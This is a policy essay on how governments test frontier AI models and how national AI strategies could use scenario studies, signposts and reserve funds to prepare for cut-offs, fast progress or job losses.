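On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to *The Straits Times*. The restriction had been public for less than three weeks, much like the June cut-off. Two days later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, still listed sharing with foreign governments among the things the unpublished framework might forbid.

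The companies may also have been less willing to have their models tested than the British mandate assumed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Anthropic had good reason to avoid annoying Washington after June, so this is only weak evidence that it had changed its mind about testing. The reason hardly matters for Britain. Its institute has the largest published budget and probably the best record of any, but a company or a foreign government can still cut off its access to models.

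### If progress is fast, rivalry grows, or companies refuse

Fast progress would hurt every institute that waits for a release. The British one would adapt better than most, because its founders asked it to prevent surprise, and its researchers could pursue that aim by studying how companies use models internally, if the companies allowed it. OpenAI has proposed something similar for CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for a stronger CAISI that would also measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own successors. A review triggered by cyber skills alone could miss this, since a model might greatly speed up AI research without being unusually good at hacking.

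If governments came to see testing as part of their rivalry, CAISI would have the easiest time politically, because its mandate already includes judging foreign AI and defending American companies from foreign rules. But its findings would persuade fewer people abroad. A Brazilian ministry reading that DeepSeek's models are unsafe may remember that the testers work for DeepSeek's main rival, even though the numbers are probably correct. CAISI could address this by publishing enough of its method for others to repeat the test, but it has stopped publishing. The Chinese association would be useful mainly as a partner in talks, which are possible because Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI. The network could go on comparing methods on open models in almost any political climate, because anyone can download those models without permission.

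If companies refused to give access before release, the British institute and CAISI could test only open models and those on public sale. They could test a new model as soon as it came out, and even that late, testing would often be useful because criminals also need time to learn a new tool. The American government could press a company through export controls or its own contracts, but Britain has little leverage unless Parliament passes a law.

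Only the EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a model, mainly when a company sells that model in Europe. The office has much less testing experience than the British institute, and it has many other duties. Combining its powers with the British institute's experience would provide most of what testing before release requires, but those powers would still do little about a model that a company kept for its own researchers.

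## Governments' own scenario studies

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures. Staff from the British AI Security Institute worked on them with the science department and the chief scientific adviser's office. In one, the US government at first keeps the best AI systems to itself. Its closest intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. The Government Office for Science published the report on 15 June 2026, three days after the American order against Anthropic's newest models. The drafters were still checking references on 20 May, so they probably wrote the passage before the order.

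Officials have examined many of the assumptions behind national AI strategies, sometimes well, but strategies that changed as a result are much harder to find.

### Four studies

Other governments have had similar help. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents scenarios written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Nine government delegations commented on them. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa hosted by CIGI, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents scenarios written for European policymakers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

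| Study | Who ran it | What varies | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | British government; 12 departments joined the workshops | Capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses, global cooperation | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off |
| Hobbs and colleagues | OECD staff; not an official OECD view | Speed of progress, scored on nine abilities | Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates |
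| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | CIGI and the Privy Council Office | Capability, human control, number of leading developers | AI Stall, Precarious Precipice, Hypercompetition, Hyperpower, Rogue ASI (uncontrollable superintelligence) |
| Özcan and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress, concentration of development | Five, from a plateau to a take-off, each with two endings |

The warnings go further than most national strategies. British officials wrote that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential" harm if governments do not act. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prepare for superintelligence within five years. Özcan and colleagues see no business-as-usual future and think AI could concentrate power at Europe's expense. Hobbs and colleagues are more reserved, but they find too little evidence to rule out either a standstill or systems that surpass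 people. Neither they nor the British officials give probabilities.

The four teams are not fully independent. Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of race rhetoric, each advised both the British office and the Brussels think tank. Cass-Beggs, who used to run strategic foresight at the OECD, also advised the Brussels team, according to the acknowledgements in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. Agreement among the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be.

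Scenario writers also have to leave futures out. For its original set, the British office took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the inconsistent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13. The Centre for Future Generations used nine yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations. To keep the number of scenarios manageable, its researchers dropped those in which powerful open-weight models are available without large-scale misuse, although they did not think such a world unlikely. India's plan depends on roughly that world, so an Indian official would not find it in this study.

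### Which futures already look less likely

Hobbs and colleagues start from evidence that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has doubled about every seven months. Their fastest scenario defines acceleration precisely enough to check, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, which make the tasks about a thousand times longer, would take 70 months at a steady pace and about 46 with the speed-up.

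The British officials cite newer figures from METR, an American organisation that evaluates models. In March 2024, leading models had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person roughly four minutes. By February 2026, they had the same chance on tasks that take a person 12 hours, which means the task length doubled about every three months. This trend is rough because it rests on two data points, and software is one of the things AI does best. Even so, AI has been improving faster on this measure than the initial pace in the OECD's fastest scenario.

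The Plateau scenario from Brussels can also now be compared with events. In it, by late 2026 investors have stopped funding ever-larger models and policymakers have largely lost interest in an AI arms race. Neither has happened. The dates make the study more useful because officials can check its predictions as time passes, and a European official who had done so would now be planning less for a plateau.

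### Looking for a changed measure

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan has no visible link to the government's scenarios, although it is the strategy where one would most expect it, because the department behind the plan also worked on the 2026 scenarios. The Government Office for Science had made an earlier set in 2023, but its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* came out only in April 2025, three months after the plan. The 2026 study cites the American action plan but not the British one.

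The scenarios would have been a hard test for the British plan, whose aims include the fastest AI adoption in the G7. In Transformation Economy, adoption scores five out of five, but unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit goes to American companies. Ministers would have met their adoption target without getting the growth that was supposed to justify it. In Augmented Growth, adoption is almost as high, but the economy booms because AI mostly makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. A government that tracked only adoption would struggle to tell the two scenarios apart until the layoffs began.

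Canada's case is similar. The business-adoption target in its AI for All strategy has no visible connection to the Ottawa workshop. It doesn't contradict Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who recommend wider adoption of reliable AI, but they pair promoting adoption with the AI Stall scenario, which they consider unlikely. For the other four scenarios, they mostly suggest managing disruption and cooperating internationally.

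There is no visible link in Europe either. Özcan and colleagues stopped updating their study in April 2025, the month of the EU's AI Continent Action Plan, so it could only have influenced later measures. The Commission bases its case for its 2026 cloud law on market shares. In one of the study's more hopeful endings, the first European gigafactory is nearly finished by late 2027, about a year before the real ones are likely to open.

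The OECD paper does not correspond to any single national strategy. India was among the delegations that commented on the paper, but India's own guidelines had put scenario planning last.

Missing citations are weak evidence that the scenarios went unused, since strategies seldom list their sources and officials may have used the scenarios in private. The British office says departments across government have used them to test policies. But if the scenarios had changed a strategy's measures, the change would be visible even without a citation, and none of these strategies has a measure that depends on which scenario comes true.

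### How far experts disagree

A strategy written for one future also hides the disagreement among people who follow the subject. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations ran between 30 April and 16 June 2026. The council emailed its own members and those of a network of foreign-policy institutes, and 362 people answered at least part of the questionnaire. Respondents used a slider from 0 (two or three actors) to 100 (dozens) to show how widely they expected the ability to build frontier AI to be spread in 2035.

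The experts were divided, with 46% expecting concentration and 54% expecting diffusion. Only 10% put the slider between 40 and 60. An average would probably land near the middle, where few of them expect the world to be. They agreed much more about AI governance, which over 80% thought would be more fragmented than coherent. That is a problem for any plan that relies on an international agreement.

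The sample is not broadly representative. North America is home to 84% of the respondents who gave a location, and only 39% of respondents rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI. Answers also varied with age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older.

These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, but a minister who treated them as probabilities would reach opposite decisions depending on which experts' figure she used. In the earlier invented example, a middle power can either adopt foreign models or build supply-chain leverage. If the two worlds on each side of the divide are as likely as each other, adoption has the higher expected payoff only when the chance of good, cheap models for everyone is above about 64%. The minister would therefore choose adoption using the older experts' figure of roughly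 68%, and leverage using the younger experts' 39%.

### Why a government might keep its doubts to itself

Publishing doubts has drawbacks. If British ministers published a one-in-three chance that Washington would withdraw its best models, investors in British data centres would ask for better terms, and American officials might take the figure as a sign of distrust. Starmer also did not list priority technologies because he feared exposing weaknesses.

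Some of the thinking is also secret. Intelligence officials attended the Ottawa workshop under a rule against attributing remarks to anyone. Jake Sullivan's 2022 exercise on an AI arms race became public only later, and other governments have probably held their own. Outsiders should be careful about claiming that a government never considered something. But hospitals, universities and companies also need to prepare for a cut-off, and a classified plan can't help them.

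The best argument for governments staying silent about how their plans could fail is that some plans work only if people believe in them. In 1976 a Taiwanese state research institute licensed chip technology from the American company RCA. In 1987 the government put up nearly half of the capital for TSMC, a company that would make chips designed by others, when few such customers existed. Engineers had to move home and foreign firms had to hand over their designs, and both needed to expect the company to last. A government that had spread the money over five industries, or published its odds of failure, might have ended up with nothing. Taiwan now makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to figures cited by the Government Office for Science.

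People remember Taiwan's investment in chipmaking because it worked. Britain founded a state-backed chipmaker, Inmos, in 1978 and sold it six years later. Taiwan committed in stages, starting with a small pilot plant and older technology, and had more than a decade of results before it backed TSMC.

Commitment helps most when it can make the assumption come true. Taiwan's spending helped create the engineers and customers that its plan needed, and South Korea's may do the same for a Korean model. Britain's commitment can't influence whether Washington keeps selling frontier models or how fast AI improves. When a government can't influence an assumption, confidence in it brings little benefit and leaves the government without warning time if the assumption proves wrong.

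### Plans that state their scenarios

Planners in other fields publish their scenarios without obvious harm. The Brussels team took ideas from Norway's security planning, Shell's energy scenarios and the pathways that climate scientists use. In 1993 the Pentagon announced that it would keep enough forces to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, and it published two illustrative cases, an attack by Iraq on its neighbours and an attack by North Korea on the South. Publishing them probably did more to deter attacks than to reveal American plans. It also let critics challenge the two-war assumption, which officials eventually moved away from.

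Britain already uses scenarios this way to plan its electricity grid. The grid operator publishes several energy futures every year. From 2016 it costed proposed power lines against each future and recommended the options with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best option for that future.

London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, is closer to what an AI strategy needs. The Environment Agency published it in 2012 without knowing how fast the sea would rise, and acknowledged that it might have to bring work forward. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the river walls, and fully reviews the plan every ten years. The first full review, in 2023, brought forward the date for raising the defences in inner London by 15 years, to 2050.

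Unlike the sea, a foreign government might react to a country's AI plan. AI also changes much faster than flood risk, so a ten-year review would be too slow to be useful.

### What a stress-tested AI strategy would contain

The strategy would start by naming its assumptions, which would take a few sentences. In *AI Sovereignty*, a model of competition between states, Clancy and Naugle (2026) list three assumptions and concede that all are open to valid debate. Naugle works at Sandia, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, so people close to a government can evidently name their assumptions in public.

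Each assumption then needs a signpost with a threshold, and a response that officials have agreed in advance. The table gives examples for a middle power that uses both American and open-weight models. The research threshold comes from the Centre for Future Generations, and the jobs threshold comes from the British scenarios.

| Assumption | Signpost and threshold | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
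| Open models stay close to the best | The lag reaches nine months | Cyber defence and other demanding services move to paid models from several suppliers |
| American companies can keep selling | Washington publishes technical limits on model exports, or a cut-off lasts over a week | Essential services start moving to models on domestic machines |
| Displaced workers find other jobs | Fewer than half do so | Some training money goes to income support |
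| Institutions have time to adjust | AI makes AI research three times as fast | Ministers review the whole strategy within a month |

A threshold has to leave time for the response. Suppose the country can tolerate a 12-month lag in its open models, the lag grows by half a month each month, and moving services to other suppliers takes six months. The lag will grow by three months during the move, so the move has to begin when the lag reaches nine months. A body outside the ministry should measure the lag, because officials who have promoted a plan will be slow to announce that one of its assumptions has failed.

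Reviews should be more frequent when AI is improving faster. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it roughly triples between annual reviews. If it doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold, and a yearly review is probably too slow.

The strategy also needs a reserve of uncommitted money. A tenth of the £2 billion Britain has committed to public computing would be £200 million. At the invented price used earlier, £10 million a year per department, that would keep replacement models ready in four departments for five years. Finance ministries dislike leaving money unspent, and scientists would reasonably ask for the chips now. But chips lose value quickly, while cash can be spent later on whatever is needed, so a reserve costs less in computing than in most fields.

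Finally, officials would test the plan against surprises. The British office suggests three kinds: policies that should work but fail, trends that should continue but stop, and events that nobody expects. The June cut-off was a trend that stopped, and a department that had spent an afternoon in 2025 considering that possibility might have had a second supplier ready.

### The nearest examples in 2026

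No national AI strategy from 2026 appears to have all of these elements. The American science and technology strategy of August comes closest, with its hedging and regular assessments, but it sets no threshold that would trigger a change in policy. Some other policies contain one element each. The EU's compute threshold is an automatic trigger, and Washington's chip approval for G42 has an expiry date.

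The best example of the method comes from Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the government's scenarios to test its own plans. Its officials assumed that AI would become very capable, and asked whether the health service could deploy it, whether Britain would build or buy it, and whether using it would lock hospitals into one company's platform. They compared the effects on patients, staff and social care in each scenario, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies to check whether the scenarios were credible. The published account describes this process but does not identify which plans changed or give any thresholds or reserve.

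The health department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because all three assume advanced AI. This was a sensible way to save time, since slow progress is usually easier to cope with. But it also excluded Open Frontier, in which progress slows and cheap open models let criminals attack systems faster than defenders can repair them. Such attacks often target hospitals, so the department may have left out one of the futures it most needed to examine.
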